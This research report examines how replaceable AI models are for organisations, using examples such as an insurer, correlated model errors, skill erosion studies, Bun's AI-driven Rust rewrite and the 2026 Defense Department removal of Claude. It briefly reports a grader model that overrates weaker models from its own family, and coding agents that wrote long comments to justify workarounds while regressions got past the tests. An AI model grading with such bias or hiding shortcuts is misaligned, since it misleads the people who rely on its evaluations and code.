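OpenRouter is the main public source on how much customers use each developer's models. It earns a fee on the traffic it passes on, so it benefits when customers use many models, and its users are disproportionately start-ups and programmers. Nagle and Yue estimated what its users spent with the ten largest developers in one week of September 2025. Anthropic received about 62 percent of the money, Google 19, OpenAI 8 and xAI 8, while all the open models together received about 3 percent. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares, a common measure of concentration, gives about 2.3, which means spending was as concentrated as it would be among two or three equal suppliers.

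The large American developers have since lost much of their share of tokens. Taboga, who works at the Bank of Italy and has no evident stake, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in a week of January 2026 and 23 percent in a week of July. A commentary in Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 58 percent of American firms' tokens on the platform by mid-July. The four companies' share fell because other models grew much faster, even though their own traffic almost tripled between January and July, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week.

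Closed models' share of tokens also understates their share of spending if they charge more. If they still cost six times as much as other models, as they did on average in 2025, 23 percent of tokens would account for about 64 percent of spending. Data from Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, also suggest a smaller shift. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1 percent of Ramp's customers that spent money on AI paid for a platform serving open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. Ramp's figures cover only its own customers, but they probably reflect an ordinary insurer's position better than OpenRouter's do.

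Market share does not directly measure how many alternatives a customer has. A developer with 2 percent of the market might have an excellent model for water damage. The developer's size matters if many customers want to move to it in the same month, or if the insurer doubts that it will still be in business in three years.

### When two models make the same mistake

A second model is a weak fallback if it fails on the same claims as the first. Suppose two models each get 60 of the insurer's 1,200 daily claims wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3 claims a day. If the second model failed on 40 percent of the claims the first got wrong, both would be wrong on 24.

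An insurer that runs two models can send every disagreement to a handler, but it will not notice a claim on which both make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. The study used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two rankings of language models, one run by the software platform Hugging Face and the other, called Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, it counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

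| Source | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

At the Helm rate, the two models would agree on the wrong outcome for about 14 of the insurer's 24 shared errors, and only the other 10 would reach a handler. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But pairs of accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their companies and designs differed. The insurer would naturally choose its fallback from the most accurate models, which are the most likely to repeat the main model's mistakes.

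Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A wrong option that misleads one model may mislead any model, or any person, so chance is a low standard of comparison. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right one, which would make accurate models in particular look more alike. The models tested are also now old. Still, Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, judged against the researchers' own ratings. In two other 2025 studies that they cite, Goel and colleagues found, using another measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another more than people's do.

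Kim and colleagues used the résumé data to simulate employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, an applicant would have about a 0.3 percent chance of getting no interviews. But when each employer picked one of the models at random to rank the applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got none. Similarly, if one insurer's model wrongly treats a homeowner's claim as suspicious, the next insurer's model might too, even though it comes from a different supplier.

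Correlated errors also make it harder to choose a fallback if the insurer uses its current model to grade the candidates. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade another's answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

### How quickly the leader changes

Competition among developers is still intense. Epoch AI, a research organization, counts 17 changes of lead on its index of model capabilities between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held its position for about seven weeks. Customers partly follow these changes. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and that none of the ten most used models in December existed in February.

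These 17 changes of lead are good evidence that no company has a lasting technical monopoly. They are weaker evidence that an insurer has many alternatives, because three companies overtaking one another could produce all 17. But frequent changes suggest that the leading models are close in quality, so a customer who loses the best one should usually find another nearly as good.

Most customers made little use of this choice in 2025. In a given month, about half of firms used a single model, and most of the others gave one model more than 90 percent of their work, according to Demirer and colleagues. Their data came from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, and firms may use other models elsewhere. Even so, a model that gets a few percent of the work is more likely to be an experiment than a fallback that could take over the rest.

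### Whether open-weight models are real substitutes

Open-weight models could add many independent alternatives. Demirer and colleagues found that at least ten companies offered each of 14 open models on OpenRouter, whereas most closed models had one seller. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months. For a task with a fixed standard, such as estimating the cost of repairing a flooded kitchen, this lag is temporary. If a closed model can meet the standard today, an open one may well meet it by the time an insurer finishes testing.

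Yet customers used open models less in 2025 than the models' prices and test scores would suggest. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter's traffic from May to September of that year. Closed models accounted for about 80 percent of the tokens and about 96 percent of the revenue, although they cost roughly six times as much as open ones. After allowing for price and test scores, open models got 63 to 88 percent less use than comparable closed ones. The open model Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on a science test and a programming test at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

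Quality on hard tasks explains part of this, so it does not measure lock-in alone. On the science test, open models averaged about 90 percent of closed models' scores. If a closed model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly, an open model scoring 90 percent as high gets about 72 percent right and makes about 40 percent more mistakes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares models' errors on a version of the same test with the cost of running it. It finds that open models offer the best results at low and moderate cost, while closed models have the lowest error rates, which gives customers whose mistakes are expensive a good reason to pay more.

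Customers' response to price also suggests that they see real differences between models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, finds that a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use of a model. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same model and found that a 10 percent lower price went with slightly more than 10 percent more use. Customers seem willing to change hosts for a small saving but much less willing to change models. Neither figure isolates the effect of price, and the first is especially hard to interpret because better models tend both to cost more and to attract more customers.

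Quality and price don't explain why customers neglected Qwen 235B, unless the tests missed something important. Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons, including the effort of adapting prompts, security worries, wanting a supplier they can sue, and not knowing about newer models. They could not tell how much each contributed. They found that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer and cheaper closed model, which suggests inattention as well as a preference for closed models. Their estimate that the whole market could save $24.8 billion a year assumes that customers elsewhere behave like those on OpenRouter, which had about 1 percent of the market. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software.

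For an insurer, the need for an accountable supplier may be the hardest obstacle to remove. A file of parameters comes with no support staff and no one who accepts liability. Taboga notes that customers usually buy a complete service that combines the model with tools, search, computing capacity and contractual guarantees. But the insurer can buy much of this from a company that hosts open models.

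The strongest open models of 2025 came mostly from Chinese companies, so a ban on Chinese models could remove many of them as alternatives at once. Australia and the Czech Republic have already banned DeepSeek's products from government systems. Open models may also depend more on closed ones than they appear to. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's answers. The accusation is contested, but if the companies did train on those answers, their models might have picked up some of Claude's mistakes.

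### Lindy's move to DeepSeek

Lindy, a start-up with about 25 employees, builds AI assistants and used to run them mainly on Claude. In June 2026 its chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced that it had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4. He told reporters that Lindy's bill from Anthropic had exceeded its payroll and that DeepSeek was "just 10x cheaper", according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). An American company hosts the model in the United States, so Lindy does not have to send customer data to China.

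The move was difficult. Lindy reports that an earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, passed the company's tests on stored tasks but disappointed real users, one of whom felt that his assistant had had brain surgery overnight. Lindy then compared several other models and found that the same model could score differently depending on which company hosted it. Its engineers suspected that some hosts ran compressed versions or had software faults. Hosts of the same open model may therefore not be fully interchangeable.

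Lindy's case shows that a company can replace Claude throughout a working product if the saving is large enough. But Lindy is a small software company whose engineers could build the tests, and its survival was at stake. An insurer with twelve claims handlers should not expect to switch as easily. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek* reports that Crivello also said he would return if Anthropic cut its prices. That offer is credible because Lindy has already switched once, and it gives the company more bargaining power than its size would suggest.

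### What financial regulators require

The insurer can test two models for shared errors, but it cannot easily find out which suppliers the models share or how many other insurers plan to use the same fallback. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act tries to deal with concentration in single firms and across the financial sector. Before a firm signs a contract for a critical or important function, it must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether the firm would have several contracts with the same provider or closely connected ones. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different providers. Its exit plan must cover a decline in service quality as well as the provider's failure.

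Firms also keep registers of their technology contracts, which the European supervisory authorities use to identify critical providers. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors therefore gained direct oversight of the clouds through which many firms buy models, but not of two of the main companies that develop them.

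In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies but cannot make binding rules, identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a threat to financial stability. In October 2025, it published a second report, which included a case study of the suppliers behind generative AI. It found that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring the problem and lacked good data.

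Exit plans that look sound individually can fail together. If 300 insurers all plan to move from one provider to the same rival, each plan might work alone, but the rival might have to turn most of them away if they all applied at once. Only a supervisor that had seen all the plans could compare the total capacity they require with what the rival has.

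## Loss of the human skills the AI system supplemented

If every rival provider is full, the insurer can still use people to settle claims, as long as it employs or can hire some who know how. Its twelve remaining handlers are far too few for the daily claims, and they may also be less skilled than they were three years ago. Skill erosion is the loss of a person's or an organization's ability to do a task that a machine has taken over. There are five ways an organization can lose the ability to use people in place of an AI system.

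| Process | How quickly it acts | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Practised staff stop practising | Months | Regular work without the system |
| Beginners never learn the task | From their first day, though the shortage shows years later | Full training, because they have no old skill to revive |
| The organization cuts posts and experts leave | One round of redundancies | Hiring, if other employers still have experts to lose |
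| Working knowledge ends up in code and records that no employee wrote | Days | Reading, testing and sometimes rewriting |
| Staff lose the judgement to assess a replacement | Probably years, and mostly unnoticed | Regular unaided decisions, or outside experts |

These speeds are rough estimates. Researchers have measured missed practice and missed learning in clinics and experiments, but most of what they know about lost judgement comes from case studies.

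### Endoscopists without the detector

The most direct evidence that experienced people can lose a skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy. The doctor, an endoscopist, passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with fewer cases of bowel cancer later.

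Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun to use such software. The study compared only examinations done without it, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the fall persisted after adjustment for other factors and that its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

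A comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The season changed between the two periods, and the patients may have changed too. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how much the patients could matter. Doctors there found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of patients who came for a check after earlier polyps or cancer, and in 30 percent of those who came because of symptoms. To produce the whole decline in Poland, the share of patients who came for such checks would have had to drop by more than 20 percentage points within half a year. That is a large shift, so a change in why patients came probably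 explains at most part of the decline.

The Norwegian trial also tested directly for deskilling. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
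| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors had done better with the software but did not clearly keep the gain. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate change in either direction.

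For experienced doctors, the Polish and Norwegian results differ less than their headlines suggest. The Polish study compared the odds of finding an adenoma before and after the software was introduced, and the odds ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian odds ratio, for polyps, was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). A true value of 0.8 would fit both results and would lower a detection rate of 28 percent to about 24 percent. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they would have had no reason to get worse at working without it.

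Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors treated some patients without the software while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore fade after the software is gone. If so, a hospital that loses its software would at first get something like the Polish detection rate, and some months later something like the Norwegian one. An observational study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection held up after the software arrived, but the study lasted three years, so doctors' ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

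### The accounting firm

A hospital can calculate its endoscopists' detection rates every month. Most organizations have no comparable figure for the work they automate, and may discover that a skill is gone only when the software stops. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm where this happened, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. The firm used software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of buildings, machines and other lasting property as they age. After the firm dropped the software during a major reorganization, its accountants could not complete the task and clients had serious problems, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, which draws on an interview with Rinta-Kahila.

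The study traces the loss to complacency among both the staff and the organization. As the accountants relied more on the software, they became less aware of what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its output less carefully. This made them less able to work without it, and so more reliant on it. Workers and managers may not notice this happening. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) had already described the deskilling as latent, because the automation appeared effective until managers discontinued it. The loss was not permanent, and the paper also examines how the employees and the company recovered.

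The case is convincing evidence that such a loss can stay hidden, but it covers only one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants beforehand. Some of them may have joined after the software arrived and never learned to do the task by hand. On the day the software stops, they would look no different from colleagues who were only out of practice, but they would need someone to teach them the task, while their colleagues would recover the skill after a few cases.

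Losing a skill is not always harmful. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that an organization has to let obsolete skills go if it wants the benefits of automation. The loss does harm when employees remain accountable for work they understand too poorly to take over if the automation fails. At the insurer, nobody needs to remember how to find the price of a carpet in a printed catalogue, but someone has to be able to tell a burst pipe from a slow leak. Whether a skill is obsolete also depends on what else could replace the AI system. If a second model could always take over within five working days, the insurer could let its handlers forget how to estimate unaided, provided it could still judge whether the second model was any good.

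Short interruptions are a poor test of lost skill. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks in spring 2023, but the service had been public for only four months, so hardly anyone can have forgotten how to work without it. A fall in output during such a ban would mainly reflect how useful the tool was. The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is weak evidence for the same reason, because the model had only just come out. In an outage of a few hours, people can postpone their work, so output would fall and then catch up regardless of their skills. The accounting firm is more informative because its staff had relied on the software long enough to lose the skill, and the software did not come back after a few hours.

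### Programmers who learn with AI

Beginners who start with AI may never acquire a skill that they could later revive. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this by having 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. They randomly chose which developers could use AI during the task, then tested everyone without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers with AI scored 17 percent lower and did not finish the task significantly faster. The difference in scores was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical AI user did worse than about three quarters of those who had worked without it.

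Because Shen and Tamkin assigned AI at random, differences between the developers are a less likely explanation than in the Polish study. But their study had only 52 participants, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. They also didn't test whether the developers who used AI would have caught up after a few weeks of using the library at work. Among these developers, those who delegated the task to the AI learned least, while those who engaged with its answers learned most of what the developers without AI did. However, the developers chose how to use the AI, and the less interested ones may have been more likely to delegate.

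Other experiments give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, in trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a supervised test of 211 people, however, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from participants who had the assistant explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. In an experiment with 117 participants, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

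In most of these experiments, people who asked for explanations or hints learned more than people who asked for finished work. AI can therefore teach, and there is some sign of this in medicine too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with detection software later scored better on quality measures, although it compared only six doctors. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, however, did not clearly keep their gain.

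A trainee who reads the system's estimate and then approves it is in much the same position as the developers who delegated. The insurer could hide the estimate until the trainee has written down a figure and a reason, then reveal it and ask the trainee to explain any difference. This would slow the trainee down for months, and managers who count settled claims may not tolerate it. If the insurer waits until the system has gone, it will have to train people from the beginning, with few experienced handlers to teach them.

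### Fewer young workers

Good training produces experts only if employers take on beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks young Americans' employment using records from ADP, a payroll company. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could affect, then compares the most exposed two fifths with the rest.

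From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

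Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The data therefore show little sign that existing experts have lost their jobs to AI on a large scale, although a single employer may have cut most of a department, as the insurer did. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or risen where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces book learning more easily than knowledge gained through practice, which would put beginners at a disadvantage.

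Remote work could explain much of the same pattern. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) shows that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Beginners need supervision and learn from colleagues nearby, so remote work makes them more expensive to employ and slower to improve. Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they examined each factor alone, a large difference in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they examined both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

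The timing also supports their view. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) cites New York Fed research that links jobs that can be done remotely to as much as 64 percent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

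Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. In one comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work reduced this gap only to 15 points. Adjusting for education and interest rates as well reduced it to 8 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so the true gap could be zero. Something else that affects graduates' jobs may have caused the relative decline, or AI may mainly affect employment in jobs that need a degree, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

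The two teams also measured different things. If a firm hires fewer people of every age, it will employ fewer young workers, but the junior share of its new hires may not change. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, while the gap in the payroll data kept widening into 2026, years after the big shift to remote work. Remote work probably explains a good part of the earlier decline and AI more of the recent widening, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect. The gap they found is also larger than the one in national surveys, perhaps because their sample contains many large firms and exposed occupations.

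Hiring fewer trainees reduces the future supply of experts, whichever cause is right. Suppose that insurers together take on 1,000 trainees a year and that half of them become experts after five years. If the insurers cut their intake by a fifth, the supply of new experts stays at 500 a year for five years and then falls to 400. If they notice the drop in the sixth year and restore the intake at once, the supply will not recover until the eleventh. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler expect better management of remote staff to solve much of the problem. If AI has taken over the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn, employers will have to pay for training whose cost was once covered by the beginners' work.

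An insurer that has lost its experts can hire replacements from its competitors within months if it pays enough. This does not increase the total number of experts, so it fails when many firms try it at once. An exit plan that depends on a rival provider's spare capacity has the same weakness. Competition for experienced people may already be growing. Fortune (2026) reports that between 2017 and 2025 entry-level hiring fell by 14 to 29 percent, depending on the country, while senior hiring rose by 5 to 21 percent.

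### A million lines of code in eleven days

An organization can keep all its experts and still lose track of its own work if AI produces the work faster than they can read it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and tests software written in JavaScript. Its 535,496 lines were written in the programming language Zig, and its developers spent much of their time on memory errors. Another language, Rust, detects or prevents many of these errors automatically. In May 2026, Sumner used AI agents to translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and could not have fixed or improved Bun in the meantime.

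He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the discussion became a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial with three files, he had them translate all 1,448. One agent translated each file, at least two others looked for errors, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once and produced 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first, but further rounds repaired it until it passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms. At list prices, the work cost around $165,000.

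The translation added just over a million lines of code. At an assumed careful reading pace of 300 lines an hour, one person would need about two working years to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but for the rest he relied on the tests, which make more than a million checks, and the agents that looked for errors. When he found a recurring fault, he usually changed the agents' instructions and let them correct it. For example, some agents had begun to write long comments to justify workarounds, so he added a rule to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it.

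Sumner lists 19 known regressions that still got through, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the old code had 2,048. This reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. An employee who had written that line would probably have remembered that the number was temporary, but when an AI writes the code, the only record may be a comment that nobody has read.

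Sumner says his team can still maintain the code because it closely follows the old structure, so anyone who understood the Zig version will understand the Rust one. This is plausible for a translation, but if agents wrote a program from scratch, employees would have no earlier version to draw on. His account appeared only eight weeks after the new code went in, and his team works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. The team also still uses AI for maintenance: automatic tests send the bugs they find to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review. The account is therefore good evidence of how fast AI can produce working code, but weaker evidence that people could maintain that code alone.

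Unlike the insurer's claims system, finished code can run without the model that wrote it. Sumner used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for the translation, but the suspension of Fable 5 could not stop the finished program. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely attributes that suspension to American export controls. Willison (2026) found the Rust version's file names inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An organization with software of this kind notices its dependence on AI only when the software has to be changed.

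AI can also make old systems easier to replace. Agents might trace which of the insurer's programs use the codes from its old letter-sorting model, a job nobody has had time to do by hand. Sumner writes that until recently, a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language. Bun's tests were written in a third language and applied equally to the old and new versions, so Sumner could check the result without reading all of it. Few organizations have a million checks for their own software, and an insurer has no comparable checks for judgements about water damage.

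### Judging a replacement

Whether the insurer replaces the AI system with another model, a firm of surveyors or new recruits, somebody at the insurer has to decide whether the replacement's estimates are good enough. If nobody can, the insurer may reject a sound substitute or accept a poor one. The loss of judgement therefore weakens every substitute, including those that don't use the insurer's own staff to make the estimates.

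People can lose judgement without any visible failure. The abilities that declined at the accounting firm included assessing output, so the people who should have noticed the problem were becoming less able to do so. The risk is greatest where mistakes take a long time to show. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within seconds, but an endoscopist who misses an adenoma may not find out for years. An insurer that pays 9,000 euros for damage worth 7,000 may never find out, because the customer has no reason to complain.

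Real outcomes can partly replace expert judgement. The insurer could compare past estimates with the final repair bills, which would show whether the system regularly sets its figures too low. But repair firms may charge up to the approved sum, which would make an estimate that is too high look accurate. Outside surveyors could assess a sample of damaged homes without seeing the system's figures. They would cost far more per claim than the system does, but the insurer would need fewer of them to check the system than to replace it.

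Regular unaided work would maintain both skill and judgement. If the insurer set aside 5 percent of its claims for handlers to settle before they saw the system's estimate, that would be 60 claims a day, or three handlers' work. In a month it would have about 1,200 independent decisions, which it could use to check the present system and any successor. Trainees could work on the same claims under supervision.

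This may not be enough practice. The Polish endoscopists each still performed an average of about 11 examinations a month without the software, and their detection rate fell anyway. Under the 5 percent rule, each of the twelve handlers would settle about 100 claims a month unaided, but only a few of those might involve the difficult kinds of water damage. The insurer could deliberately include more of the difficult ones. It would also have to start while it still employs people who learned the work before the system arrived. Handlers who have only seen the system's estimates are likely to repeat its mistakes, so their unaided decisions would be a poor check on it.

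## The removal of Claude from the US Defense Department in 2026

In March 2026 the US Defense Department ordered its commanders to remove Anthropic's model Claude from their systems within 180 days. The United States was at war with Iran, and no other company's model was running on the department's classified networks. The department had to replace a system it used every day, and many of the people who relied on it did not want to give it up.

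### Claude's place in the department

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department added Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025 (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic received its top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the department also hired Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department therefore already had contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals when the dispute began.

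Claude was the first model the department approved for its classified networks. It was available there mostly through the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing intelligence and targeting weapons. A source told CBS News that Claude was mainly used to sift through intelligence reports, summarize them and find patterns. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* also quotes Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, who said that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and might need less than four hours to prepare the next strike. He said AI was doing work that used to take days.

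If Montgomery is right, some of these users could tolerate a gap of only a few hours. Almost everyone who estimated how long it would take to replace Claude said months. The department could therefore give up Claude without harming its operations only if Claude kept running until another model was ready.

### The dispute and the order

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible. The department answered that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited, and that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command",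 according to a statement quoted in Fortune (2026). Amodei replied that the restrictions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. A military has good reason to avoid a supplier whose terms might rule out a lawful operation, and a company can reasonably refuse a use for which it thinks its product is unfit.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which allows the government to exclude it from defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats implied opposite views of whether the department could manage without Claude.

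Accounts of the designation give dates from 27 February to 5 March because it happened in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces the designation on X |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal determination |
| 4 March | The department notifies Anthropic by letter |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signs the 180-day order |
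| 9 March | Senior leaders receive the order, and Anthropic sues in two courts |

Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth's post directing the department to make the "supply-chain risk" designation. A court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) dates the designation to 3 March. CBS News gives 5 March, probably because the decision became public that day.

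Davies's memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. It also required contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work within the same 180 days, ending on 2 September. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". Applicants also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. To keep Claude, a commander therefore had to argue that it was non-substitutable. The number of exemptions would show how many succeeded, but some commanders who could have made the case may not have applied because they didn't want to challenge an order from the top.

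### What people expected

The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, expected minimal disruption. Others expected the move to take much longer than that suggests.

| Who | Expectation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael | Minimal disruption | Led the negotiations with Anthropic |
| Defense One, a news site | Three months or longer to find and deploy another platform | Independent of both sides |
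| An unnamed contractor | Months to recertify systems built on Claude | Works closely with the military |
| Joe Saunders, head of RunSafe Security | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an existing one | Helped the military adopt AI chatbots |

TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* repeats Defense One's estimate. The two contractors spoke to Reuters for a 19 March report, which Military Times republished.

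Michael was predicting how much the work would suffer, and Saunders how long certification would take, so both could be right if Claude stayed in service in the meantime. But the department had allowed only six months. If Saunders was right about many systems, the department would have to extend the deadline, grant exemptions, speed up certification or leave some users without a model.

### Rebuilding Maven and going back to Excel

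Developers had used Claude Code to build many prompts and automated workflows in Maven. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Elsewhere in the department, developers were about to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Many also used Claude Code to write software. A senior official acknowledged their frustration but said they should not rely on a single tool.

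Within two weeks of the order, and long before the deadline, an official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand with tools like Microsoft Excel. The official called the change wasteful. At least some offices had therefore stopped using Claude before they had a substitute.

A technologist at the department said that some other staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to move quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. The time the department took therefore reflects reluctance as well as technical difficulty, and a more willing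 organization might have finished sooner.

Most of these sources were anonymous because they were not authorized to speak. They had also chosen Claude or built things with it, and would have to do the extra work caused by its removal. Their accounts of particular tasks are more useful than their opinion that Claude was the best model, which nobody supported with a measurement.

### The new models

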